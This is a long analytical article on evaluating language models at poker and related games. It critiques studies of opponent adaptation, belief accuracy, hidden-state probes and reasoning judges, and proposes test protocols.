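*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) applied this kind of updating to whole poker strategies instead of a single folding rate. Its program starts with 1,000 possible opponent strategies. After each hand, it multiplies the probability of each strategy by the chance that the strategy would have produced the observed actions. When a hand ends in a fold, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program adds up that chance over every hand the opponent could have held. Folded hands therefore provide some evidence, but less than hands in which both players show their cards.

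The program can use these probabilities in three ways. It can play the strategy that earns the most on average over all 1,000 candidates, play the best response to the most probable candidate, or pick a candidate at random according to the probabilities and play the best response to that one. Always responding to the most probable candidate is risky because the program may never try the plays that would show its guess is wrong.

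Southey and colleagues tested the approach in 200-hand matches of Leduc Hold'em, a small game they designed for research, with six cards, one private card per player, one shared card and two betting rounds. Within 20 hands, one of the 1,000 strategies had usually become far more probable than the rest. Against opponents drawn from the same pool of possible strategies, the Bayesian players won more than both an equilibrium player and Vexbot, an older program that relied on observed frequencies. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are the easiest case for the Bayesian players. In two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the Bayesian player had almost no advantage over Vexbot after 200 hands.

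Vexbot had a fault that also matters for language models. It could wrongly predict that an opponent would always have the winning hand at the showdown. It would then fold every time, so it never saw the hands that would have corrected the prediction.

The method also assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes, which Southey and colleagues call unrealistic. In Kuhn poker, for example, one of the scripted opponents in *AlphaExploitem* bets and calls only with the King. Over both seats, an equilibrium player breaks even against it. A best response bluffs with every Jack, bets every King, never bets or calls with the Queen, and wins a quarter of a chip per hand. But if the opponent notices and adapts, the same strategy can lose up to 5/12 of a chip per hand. Exploiting the opponent is therefore worthwhile only if its strategy stays the same for long enough.

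### What 100-hand matches can show

Game Arena is the largest poker test designed to measure adaptation in language models. Older computer poker competitions mostly treated every hand as a separate game, partly because long histories were hard for programs to use. Language models can read a history as text, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included the full record of the episode so far in the prompt. The record follows the format of the online poker site PokerStars, which the models have probably seen often in training. The researchers set each episode at 100 hands, which they judged long enough for a model to adapt and short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

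The record also reveals both players' cards, so it can show a model, for example, that its opponent has re-raised only with pairs and aces, whereas a human would see only the re-raises.

The published results don't show how much of each model's chip winnings came from adapting to its opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report win rates averaged over all 100 hands, with no comparison between early and late hands and no matches without the history. GPT-5.2 may have finished first because it learned its opponents' habits, or because it played better from the first hand. Grok 4's big wins over weak opponents aren't clear evidence of adapting either, because it may have re-raised everyone equally often.

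A rising win rate within episodes would be some evidence of learning, and anyone can check for one because all the hands are public. With a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 17 bb/100 between the first and second halves of a model's episodes. A flat win rate would prove little, because the opponent is learning too and neither player gains if both adapt equally well.

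A model's actions are better evidence of adaptation than the chips it wins. Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to a raise far more often than GPT-5.2 did, so a model that adapts should raise more weak hands against Gemini. Each pair played 10,000 hands in each seat, which is enough to measure a model's raising rate against each opponent to within about one percentage point. The published rates combine all nine opponents, so they can't show whether a model adapts. An analyst should also check whether the difference between opponents grows during an episode, because a model might play differently from the first hand based on what it already knows about its opponent. The example record that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print names both models, one of them "GPT-5 mini".

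### Whether notes about opponents help

Some tests let models keep notes on each opponent. Testers can read these notes to see what a model believes, but they still have to check whether the notes are accurate and whether they help the model win chips.

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) seated three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 at a poker table for 100 hands. Each copy started with 10,000 chips, and the blinds were 50 and 100. Lin and Hou varied whether agents could keep a file of notes between hands, and whether their prompt included advice on poker strategy or only an instruction to play poker and track their opponents. Each of the four combinations ran for five sessions, 20 in all.

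They graded the notes from level 0, where the agent records nothing about any particular opponent, to level 5, where it describes what an opponent thinks of the agent. A label such as "aggressive player" is level 2, and a prediction such as "when he checks the turn after betting the flop, he's likely weak" is level 3. They also separated simple bluffs from targeted ones, which an agent makes because it expects that particular opponent to fold.

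| Notes | Poker advice | Highest level of notes | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a targeted bluff | Agreement with a tight preflop chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 67% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 68% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% | 79% |
| No | No | 0 | 19.8% | 0% | 78% |

Agents with notes usually labelled their opponents within the first seven hands and were making predictions by hands 8 to 15. One agent noted that an opponent named Doyle folded to aggression on the turn. It then raised with a nine and a six on three streets in a row until Doyle folded. Lin and Hou conclude from this pattern that persistent memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend.

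The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look because the grading relies on notes, and agents without memory were told not to create or open any files. With no notes to grade, they could hardly have scored above 0. They may still have used the earlier play in their context window without writing anything down. The zeros for targeted bluffs have the same problem if the graders looked for the agent's reasons in its notes. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the instructions were unequal and suggest adding agents that write reflections but cannot keep them.

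The best part of the study is a check on whether the agents' notes about their opponents were true. Of the 56 labels that agents gave to opponents, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, such as calling a player aggressive who raised more than the rest of the table. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference is well within chance (p = 0.50). With so few labels, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 68%. Stronger labels did tend to go to players whose behaviour was further from the table's average (a correlation of 0.36). But knowing that an opponent is unusual is of little use without also knowing, for example, whether they fold too much or too little.

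Low accuracy is expected when all three players are the same model. They differ only because of random sampling, the cards and the notes, so there may have been few real habits to find. After writing a label, agents changed their play about twice as much as agents without notes did at arbitrary points (0.51 against 0.27 on a combined measure), but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.26). If the effect is real, the agents were acting on labels that were hardly better than guesses.

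A wrong note can also keep an agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it, as Vexbot's beliefs did. Lin and Hou quote a note that describes Doyle as calling too much and advises never calling his river bets with one pair. An agent that follows this advice will rarely see what Doyle was betting with.

The study also doesn't show that the notes helped agents win chips. All three players at a table were in the same condition, so any chips an agent won came from opponents with the same advantages. The gap between the richest and poorest player was larger with notes and advice than with advice alone (45,246 chips against 22,535), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The larger gap also exceeds the 30,000 chips that three players bring to the table, so either players bought in again or the figure is wrong. Seating one agent with notes against two without would have tested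 directly whether the notes helped.

Lin and Hou also interpret the lower agreement with the preflop chart as deliberate exploitation. As they note, the chart recommends playing far fewer hands than a player should at a three-player table, so departing from it could equally be better play in general.

Claude Sonnet 4, the model that played, also graded the notes. GPT-4o regraded 127 of the 2,950 snapshots and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A simple keyword search agreed only moderately, at 0.44. This is reasonable evidence that the grades describe the text of the notes consistently, but not that the notes describe the opponents accurately.

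*Poker Arena* avoids the problem of identical players by seating seven different models together, and it hides their names behind aliases such as "Player 1". The models had three layers of memory:

- the current hand, with its betting history and the model's own earlier reasoning
- a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which the model could rewrite after every hand
- a lifetime store that could carry the notebook over to later sessions.

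*Poker Arena*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ran 50 sessions of 20 hands each. Its abstract mentions 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, but 1,000 is the total. A 20-hand session is too short to learn much about six opponents. The prompt also listed how often each opponent had entered pots and raised, so the models did not have to keep count themselves.

Half of the "Opponent Reading" score measures how much a model's mix of actions changes depending on which opponents are still in the hand. The other half is a rating of the model's written reasoning by three language models. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.46. Chance variation raises the first half, since two small samples of the same play never match exactly, and neither half measures whether the model's reads of its opponents were correct. On a separate adaptability score, all seven models were too close to tell apart.

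*Poker Arena* tested the effect of memory by running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 through ten sessions of ten hands, once with a notebook from earlier play and once with an empty one. The deals were the same in both conditions. The paper concludes that memory helped GPT-5.4, hurt Kimi K2 and slightly hurt Claude.

| Model | Average chips per session, condition A | Condition B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
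| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.09 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 100 hands per condition. More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about which condition had the memory. It is condition A in the main text, but condition B in the table of session results and the notes on how the experiment ran. If the table and notes are right, GPT-5.4 did worse with memory and the other two models did better. The experiment therefore can't show whether memory helps any of these models.

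### Opponents with different styles

An older study, *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), came closer to a real test of adaptation because its opponents differed from each other in known ways. GPT-4 played 100 games of Leduc Hold'em against each of four programs. The prompts had it describe the opponent's habits from the record of earlier games, estimate the probability of each card the opponent might hold, predict the opponent's response to each possible plan, and then choose a plan.

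GPT-4 won 142 chips from NFSP, a program that had learned by playing itself and that always called. It won 45 from DQN, another learning program, and 24 from DMC, the method behind DouZero. It lost 22 to CFR+, a refined version of counterfactual regret minimisation that plays close to equilibrium. A player can win or lose up to 14 chips in one game, so only the result against NFSP is clearly more than luck.

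GPT-4's style changed sensibly with the opponent. It raised often against CFR+, which tended to fold weak hands, and least often against DQN, which raised with most hands and never folded. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence of adaptation, which it may be, but Leduc Hold'em allows only two bets per round, so an opponent who raises constantly leaves GPT-4 less room to raise whether or not it has noticed the habit. Guo and colleagues also warn that heavy bluffing loses chips to an opponent who recognises it.

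Like Game Arena, this test showed GPT-4 the opponent's card after every game. In a 50-game comparison, GPT-4's loss to CFR+ rose from 16 chips to 45 when the card was hidden, and its winnings from DMC fell from 36 to 18. These samples are too small to prove that seeing the cards helped, but revealing them probably affects results, so testers should report whether they do it.

*AlphaExploitem* tests the same player with and without the record of its earlier hands against an opponent, a control that the language-model studies lack. The player is a neural network trained for poker, not a language model. After training, it played scripted opponents in Leduc Hold'em and won 1.10 big blinds per hand with the record and 0.54 with the record hidden. About half of its winnings therefore came from learning about the opponent during the match. The other half came from general habits that beat weak players,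 and a comparison with equilibrium play alone would have counted part of that as adaptation too.

Researchers have begun to test language models against fixed opponents outside poker. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model plays against five fixed strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the prompt gives the exact action probabilities of two possible opponents, so a tester can calculate what the model should believe after each round.

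### A protocol for testing adaptation

No published poker test of a language model appears to combine scripted opponents, a change in those opponents' playing style, and a control in which the model can't see earlier hands, although a single test could include all three.

1. Build the opponents from an equilibrium strategy and change one habit in each. One might fold to 70% of pot-sized bets on the last round and another to 30%. A model that always bluffs will win from the first and lose to the second, while a model that adapts will gain from both. *AlphaExploitem* prints complete probability tables for 14 Kuhn poker opponents and 20 in Leduc Hold'em, which a tester can copy.
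2. Include the unchanged equilibrium strategy as an opponent. A model that finds habits where there are none may lose chips to it by making plays that are wrong against any opponent.
3. Run every match twice with the same deals, once with the earlier hands in the prompt and once without. The difference in win rate is the part of the gain that comes from learning. A third run, with a record of hands against a different opponent, would show whether a long prompt changes the model's play by itself.
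4. Hide the opponents' names, and give the same instructions in every condition. A prompt that tells the model to exploit its opponent tests whether it can. Leaving that out tests whether it will do so unprompted.
5. Change the opponent's style midway without announcing it. One of the Kuhn opponents in *AlphaExploitem* switches between constant aggression and constant folding every 50 hands. Suppose a 70% folder turns into a 30% folder after ten responses. After ten more, the model will have seen about ten folds in 20, and if it counts all hands equally it will conclude that it faces an equilibrium player. Meanwhile each bluff that used to earn 0.4P loses 0.4P. The tester should report how many hands the model takes to change its bluffing rate, as well as the chips it loses in the meantime.
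6. Ask the model now and then how often it thinks the opponent folds, and compare the answer with the script. Ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't prompt the model to start looking.

The cost of this test depends on the game. In poker, if AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to 40 bb/100, detecting a gain of 20 bb/100 between the runs with and without history takes about 6,300 hands in each run. At the price of GPT-5.4's benchmark run in March 2026, that is about $4,800 for one model against one opponent, and long histories would raise the cost.

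Kuhn poker is a better place to start than Hold'em because the test needs fewer hands. Against the opponent who bets and calls only with the King, a model can win up to a quarter of a chip per hand on average. Since no hand wins or loses more than two chips, a few hundred hands per condition are enough to detect a model that achieves most of that gain. A model that fails in Kuhn poker, with its three cards and 12 situations, is unlikely to adapt well in Hold'em. Success would be weaker evidence about how the model would do in Hold'em, where the evidence about an opponent is spread over far more situations.

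## Finding whether an error lies in the reading, the belief or the action

A model that fails to adapt in Kuhn poker may have misread the cards or the betting, read them correctly but formed a wrong belief about the opponent's card, or formed a sensible belief but chosen an action that does not follow from it. Chip losses alone don't show which error occurred, so a tester also has to record how the model described the situation and what it said the opponent held.

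### Misread cards

Reading is the easiest step to check because the harness has the right answer. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, each model explained every action in one or two sentences, and some explanations described cards that were not there. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting mistook unsuited hands for suited ones, or the reverse, about 2% of the time. Holding the ace of hearts and the six of spades, it justified a raise by citing the hand's "strong suited playability". Every language model in the benchmark made such mistakes, mostly before the flop, and the error then carried through the rest of the hand.

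Some misreadings were worse. Claude Opus 4.5 misread the eight of diamonds on the board as the king of diamonds, concluded that the board held a pair of kings, and gave that as a reason to check. Gemini 3 Pro described a board with two queens of spades. GPT-4 called an eight and a seven "86s", and wrote that both players had five of a kind when the board showed three fives.

The printed suit mistakes may come from the card notation. The benchmark writes a card as a rank and a letter, so the nine of spades is 9s. Poker players also put an s after two ranks to mean "suited", so Q9s means a queen and a nine of the same suit. In all five printed examples the second card is a spade, though only about a quarter of unsuited hands would end in a spade by chance. In one example, the queen of diamonds and nine of spades, Qd9s, became Q9s in the explanation. Five hand-picked examples cannot confirm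 this cause, but a tester could easily check it by writing the suits out in words.

Misread suits probably explain little of GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100. If it misreads two hands in 100, each misreading would have to cost 8 big blinds to account for the whole loss. Being suited adds only two or three percentage points to a hand's chance of winning, so a wrong call or fold before the flop usually costs a fraction of one big blind. A misreading that lasts until a late betting round can cost far more, as when a player calls a large bet hoping for a flush it cannot make. Provost and colleagues also think that such errors explain only part of the gap.

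A wrong word in the explanation does not prove that the model acted on it, since a model that reasons at length before answering may make the slip only in its summary. A tester can check by comparing how the model played the hands it wrongly called suited with how it plays the same ranks when they are suited. To measure reading errors directly, the tester can ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to list its cards, the shared cards, the pot, the amount needed to call and the best hand it can make, then use a program to mark the answers.

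The prompt may be wrong. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models at Limit Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Its prompt states that each player receives one private card, which is true of Leduc Hold'em, but then lists two. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model in the test, called the two of clubs and ten of hearts a "suited connector", which means two cards of neighbouring ranks in the same suit. The prompt may not have caused that mistake, but a tester should rule out errors in the test harness before blaming the model.

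### One hand of Kuhn poker in three steps

Suppose Ann holds the Queen and checks, and Bob bets. He has the Jack or the King, which were equally likely before he bet. Bob bets every King and a third of his Jacks, as an equilibrium player does. In six such hands, he would hold each card three times, and would bet the King all three times and the Jack once. Ann's correct belief is therefore a 1/4 probability that he has the Jack and a 3/4 probability that he has the King.

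If Ann folds, she loses the 1 chip she put in at the start. If she calls, she wins 2 or loses 2. With a probability p that Bob has the Jack, calling earns on average

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This equals −1, the result of folding, when p = 1/4, so calling and folding are worth the same under the correct belief. Ann should call if she puts p higher and fold if she puts it lower.

To score a stated belief, a tester can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two probability distributions:

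distance(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If the correct probabilities are 1/4 for the Jack and 3/4 for the King, but Ann says the two cards are equally likely, her distance from the correct belief is ½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/2 − 3/4|) = 0.25.

| Ann's stated chance of a Jack | Her action | Does the action follow from the belief? | Distance from the correct belief |
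|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | call or fold | yes | 0 |
| 1/2 | call | yes | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | fold | no | 0.25 |
| 0 | fold | yes | 0.25 |
| 0 | call | no | 0.25 |

A player who says 50/50 has learned nothing from Bob's bet. If she calls, she is consistent but wrong. If she folds, she is also inconsistent, because at 50/50 calling breaks even on average and folding loses 1 chip. None of these players loses extra chips on average against this Bob, so the error shows only in her stated belief. Against a Bob who never bluffs, calling would lose her one more chip than folding each time.

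The distance between a stated probability and the true one does not show which action the stated probability supports. When the true probability is 1/4, answers of 0 and 1/2 are equally far from it, but the first supports folding and the second calling. Near the break-even point, moving from 0.24 to 0.26 reverses the right action while the distance stays at 0.01. To test whether a model's actions follow from its beliefs, a tester should therefore use situations in which one action is clearly better, such as when Bob is known to bluff with every Jack.

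Against a Bob who bets every hand, 50/50 is right and Ann should call.

### Stated beliefs compared with actions

Kingston and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to three open models, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (13 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc Hold'em, Goofspiel (a game of hidden simultaneous bids), Liar's Dice and Dark Hex (a board game in which the players cannot see each other's stones). Their four opponents were a program that always bets, one that had learned by playing itself, one that plays close to equilibrium, and one that works out its best response from an estimate of the hidden state. Each model played 10,000 hands against each opponent in each game.

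At every decision, the model chose its action in one call. In a second call, which did not show that action, it gave the probability of each hand the opponent might hold. The correct belief was the one given by Bayes' rule if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. An action counted as consistent if it was a best response to the model's stated belief.

| | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
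| Distance of stated beliefs from the correct ones | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| The same, for a player who never updates | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| The same, for a player who calls everything equally likely | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Share of actions that follow from the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| The same, for actions chosen at random | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

The models' beliefs were better than an even spread over all possibilities but worse than those of a player who works out the odds at their first decision and never revises them. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because many decisions come early in a hand, when there is little to update on. At decisions after a player's first in the hand, the distance rose to between 0.420 and 0.428. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's distance at those decisions was 0.50, the same as a player who never updates. For example,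 a player who holds the Jack, checks and faces a bet would score 0.50 by treating the Queen and King as equally likely. The player should be certain of the King, because an equilibrium opponent never bets the Queen there.

Some belief errors come from failing to count cards. Leduc Hold'em has two cards of each rank, so a player who holds one King and sees the other on the table knows that the opponent has none. Although this was explicit in the prompt, the models still gave the impossible rank some probability. This mistake accounts for nearly all of the 5% to 10% of Leduc beliefs that did not match the set of possible cards.

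The share of consistent actions means little unless it is compared with chance. A random action is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker, which offers two actions, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. OLMo's 52% in Kuhn poker is therefore about what guessing would give, while Qwen's 44% in Liar's Dice is more than three times the chance level.

In Kuhn poker, Qwen's actions were the best response to its own stated belief 63% of the time and to the correct belief 52% of the time. Mistral's figures were 67% and 48%. Both models seem to have acted partly on wrong beliefs, so better beliefs should improve their play. In Leduc Hold'em, both models' actions were the best response to the correct belief more often than to their stated belief (66% against 62% for Qwen, 65% against 55% for Mistral), so the stated belief probably did not drive those choices.

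The mismatch has another possible explanation, which Kingston and colleagues acknowledge. In the belief prompt, they tell the model to assume an opponent who cannot be exploited and set out the updating in three steps, but in the action prompt they do not describe the opponent. In Ann's position, a model might answer the belief question with a 10% chance of a Jack and still call, because it allowed for an opponent who bluffs a lot when it chose the action. Each answer would be reasonable by itself. Against the program that always bets, calling would be right, but the scoring would count it as an error.

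A tester can avoid this by describing the opponent in the same words in both prompts and scoring beliefs against the opponent the model actually faces. The tester can also ask half the belief questions before the action and half after it, in case the order matters, and ask some of them twice. If a model's two answers to the same question differ by 0.1 on average, the tester cannot expect its stated beliefs to match its actions perfectly.

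### Models that play the same action whatever they hold

A tester learns nothing from agreement between belief and action if the model never varies its action. A player who always calls will act in line with their stated belief whenever that belief happens to favour calling. In Kuhn poker, OLMo took the same action in a given seat with given legal actions whether it held the Jack, the Queen or the King.

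Kingston and colleagues looked for this pattern in every combination of model, game and opponent. In 38 combinations, the equilibrium program varied its action with the situation and the model saw enough different situations to do the same. The model never varied its action in 10 of these, responded to the situation throughout in 8, and responded to it only at some decisions in the other 20.

An error might come from misreading the cards or from preferring a particular word. Reversing the order of the legal actions in the prompt tests whether a model picks by position. It changed none of OLMo's 12 choices in Kuhn poker, so OLMo was sticking to the name of an action. It changed three of Mistral's nine choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that larger models choosing between actions called A and B preferred the label A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it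 was the better action, but gave B much less when B was better. They still favoured A when B came first in the list. Testers should therefore vary both the names and the order of the options.

The temperature setting also matters. At temperature 0, Kingston and colleagues found 16 combinations with an action that never varied, including some where the equilibrium program's action did not vary either. At 0.2 they found five, and OLMo no longer played rigidly in Kuhn poker. With an earlier version of the prompts, Mistral rather than OLMo had played rigidly in that game. Whether a model plays one action regardless of its cards therefore depends on the prompt and temperature as well as the model. The belief scores were much steadier, ranging from 0.252 to 0.298 at the higher temperature.

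### Beliefs read from a model's hidden states

A model may contain better information than it states. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to these numbers to predict a fact such as the opponent's card. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states carry information about that fact.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time, a word game with a hidden identity, and a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. For poker, the researchers fitted the probe on about 1,300 hands and tested it on 400 others. They also asked each model to answer with only a number when naming the card an opponent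 was most likely to hold. The probe predicted the card more accurately than the models' own answers did, and probes were also more accurate for three of the four hidden facts in the other games.

The paper concludes that the models form accurate beliefs which they fail to report. In poker there is a simpler explanation. The researchers fitted the probe to hands labelled with the true cards, so it could learn how these particular opponents bet with high and low cards, while the models had no such examples before they answered. To test this, the researchers fitted a similar formula to the visible facts of the game, without the hidden states. It did much worse than the probe on the harder targets, which suggests that the models had done some of the inference themselves. But the researchers ran this check only for Llama in the matrix games, so either explanation could still account for the poker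 result.

The paper also tests whether beliefs change by the right amount. The researchers calculated the correlation between the change in a model's log odds after each new action and the change that Bayes' rule requires. For beliefs read from hidden states, the correlation in the larger Kuhn poker game fell to less than half its starting value by the third turn. In the matrix games the same drop took about ten rounds, and the later changes in belief were also too small. A test that measures beliefs only at the start of a hand or match would miss this.

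To test whether the beliefs influence actions, the researchers changed the hidden states while the model was choosing. In poker they shifted them in the direction that the probe associates with a higher opposing card. They checked whether the model's actions moved towards those it chooses when the opponent really has a high card and bets accordingly. In the matrix games the actions moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in Kuhn poker the result was close to chance.

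Such a weak effect can mean that the model ignores an accurate belief, or that it relies on another, perhaps less accurate, estimate that the probe did not find. The paper treats both as a failure to turn available information into action. For a tester they are different faults, because in the second case the belief behind the action may itself be wrong.

The better evidence for an action error comes from matrix games and does not involve altering hidden states. A player who chose the best response to the probe's belief would have earned more than the model in about 95% of these games. Llama's play achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and best responses to the probe's belief would have achieved nearly all of the rest. The paper did not measure this in poker. The calculation in a matrix game is also very easy, and these models had to answer with a single letter. With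 GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three, so the problem is probably smaller in stronger models.

Good actions do not prove accurate beliefs either. In one version of the matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and Llama picked the best action against the true type 94% of the time. Yet the probes were worse at telling the types apart in this version than in any other.

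### Judging written reasoning

Reading a model's explanations takes less machinery than fitting probes. Dai and colleagues had eight models play Leduc Hold'em and Limit Hold'em against older poker programs and identified three recurring flaws:

- heuristic reasoning, which relies on rules of thumb instead of calculating odds and ranges
- factual misunderstanding, such as misjudging the strength of a hand
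- a "knowing-doing gap", where the action contradicts the reasoning.

GPT-4.1 mini then scored 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the explanation is free of the flaw. The table gives the Leduc Hold'em score before the Limit Hold'em score.

| Model | Principled reasoning | Factual accuracy | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 1.53 / 1.60 |
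| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 1.68 / 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.23 / 1.52 | 1.78 / 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.73 / 1.61 | 1.87 / 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 / 1.57 | 1.56 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 1.88 |

Factual accuracy rises sharply with Qwen model size, and contradictions between reasoning and action are the rarest flaw for every model. o4-mini's score of 1.85 means its 20 explanations lost three of a possible 40 points. With so few explanations, small gaps in the table mean little. In one row, GPT-4.1 mini graded its own explanations.

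Dai and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on good, medium and poor explanations they had scored by hand. They then tested it on 20 professional-style explanations written with GPT-5's help, and it gave all of them full marks. The judge can therefore recognise good reasoning, but how well it marks bad reasoning outside the tuning examples is unknown.

Their leading example of the knowing-doing gap is also doubtful. They describe Qwen2.5-3B as arguing for a fold with a three and a ten and then raising. In the transcript they print, the model has a two and a ten, calls the hand decent, argues for a raise and raises. Its action follows from its reasoning, and its mistake was misreading its cards.

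In a second transcript, GPT-4o made three errors in one answer. Holding the king of spades and the ten of clubs, it said the hand was too weak to continue with, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. It then concluded, against its own argument, that the best decision was to call, but answered "fold".

These consistency scores look much better than those from Kingston and colleagues, largely because the two tests differ. In the test that produced these scores, the model writes its reasoning and then its action in one reply, so the action can simply follow the argument. Kingston and colleagues get the belief and the action from separate calls.

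Even a perfect match would not show that the reasoning caused the action. A model may choose a raise first and then write an argument for it. A tester can check for this by editing the reasoning before the model gives its answer. In Ann's Kuhn hand, the tester could change "Bob has the Jack about half the time" to "Bob almost never has the Jack" and let the model continue. If the model calls as often as before, the sentence did not affect the decision. None of these poker studies ran such a test.

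### Separating the three errors in Hold'em

The most closely studied models are small or old, and they were tested on tiny games. Leduc Hold'em has 936 situations, while full Hold'em has vastly more. The newest models probably read and reason much better than Mistral Nemo, but a belief in full Hold'em covers about a thousand possible hands instead of two. Better models should make fewer errors and a larger game should cause more, so the error rates from the small games do not carry over to a frontier model in full poker.

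The method does carry over, at least to the last round of betting, if the opponent is a program whose strategy the tester knows. The tester can use that strategy to work out every hand the program would bet, and from those hands the model's exact chance of winning if it calls. The tester then needs only the model's own estimate of that chance. A call is profitable on average when the chance is above b / (P + 2b), where P is the pot and b is the bet. The same formula gives the right share of bluffs.

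Suppose the pot is 100, the program bets 100 and the model's true chance of winning is 30%. The model should fold because it needs a 33% chance to break even, and calling would change its stack by an average of 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10 chips. If it estimates its chance at 50% and calls, the error is in its belief. If it estimates 30% and calls, the error is in its action. The average loss is the same in both cases. If it estimates 50% and folds, it loses nothing but makes both errors, because by its own estimate a call would have won 50 chips on average.

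A model's statements about its beliefs may not match what drives its play, so the tester should also supply the right answer to one step at a time and see how much the play improves. Each decision goes to the model in four versions:

1. The ordinary prompt.
2. The same prompt with the model's hand described in words, such as "a pair of nines, no flush".
3. Version 2 with the true chance of winning added.
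4. Version 3 with the average result of each action in chips.

An improvement from version 1 to version 2 measures how much misreading hurt the model's play. An improvement from 2 to 3 measures the effect of wrong beliefs, and one from 3 to 4 measures the effect of failing to turn a correct belief into the right action. A model that still chooses the worse action in version 4 is not using the figures it was given.

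As in the test of adaptation, the tester also needs a control, here a version with irrelevant text of similar length. Supplying a belief does not always help. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* put the beliefs from its probes into the prompt, which changed the models' actions a great deal but did not consistently improve their winnings.

If each version uses a different set of 400 decisions, a difference of less than about seven percentage points in the share of correct actions could be chance. Using the same 400 decisions in all four versions makes the comparison more precise. The tester should leave out decisions where calling and folding are worth nearly the same, because either action is then correct and the model's choice can't reveal an error.

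## Testing cooperation in Fight the Landlord

A poker player has to guess only opponents' cards. For a farmer in Fight the Landlord, about half of the hidden cards belong to a partner, and the two can't talk to each other. Sometimes the farmer should give up a good play to help that partner.

### An endgame in which the greedy play loses

Suppose Bob is the landlord, and play goes from Bob to Ann to Carol. Ann has the lead and holds 3, 6, 8, 8, 8. Carol has one card left, a 5. Bob has four cards, a 4 and three kings. Everyone can see how many cards the others have, and the other three 3s have already been played.

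| Ann leads | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 with the 6 attached | Bob plays K, K, K with the 4 attached and has no cards left | Landlord |
| 6 | Carol's 5 is too low. Bob plays one king, then leads the other two, then the 4 | Landlord |
| 3 | Carol plays the 5 and has no cards left | Farmers |

The first lead gets rid of four of Ann's five cards and loses at once. Only the 3 wins whatever card Carol holds, because every card she could hold beats it. Leading the 6 works only if Carol's card is higher than a 6. Zha and colleagues print a similar position from one of DouZero's games. The program valued a lead of the 3 at 0.971, on a scale where 1 is a certain win, and a lead of the 4 at 0.808. They suggest that the 4 was valued lower because another 4 was still unaccounted for and the partner might have held it.

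In other positions the right play is to pass. Suppose Carol plays a pair of tens and has one card left, a 4. Bob, who holds an ace and a 9, passes. Ann holds Q, Q, 7, 6 and could beat the tens with her queens. If she passes, Carol leads again and wins with her last card, whatever it is. If Ann plays the queens, she takes the lead, but Bob beats her next single card with his ace and goes out with the 9.

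Seating order also matters. In the first endgame, if Ann sat right before Bob instead of right after him, he could cover her 3 with a king before Carol had a turn, and no lead would win. A test should therefore put the model in both farmer seats equally often and keep the results for each seat separate.

### Why the same behaviour is cheating in poker

The rules of Fight the Landlord make the farmers allies. Poker players have no partners, and two who secretly cooperate take chips from everyone else at the table. One form of this collusion is soft play, in which a player doesn't bet strong hands against an accomplice. Another is chip dumping, in which one player deliberately loses chips to the other.

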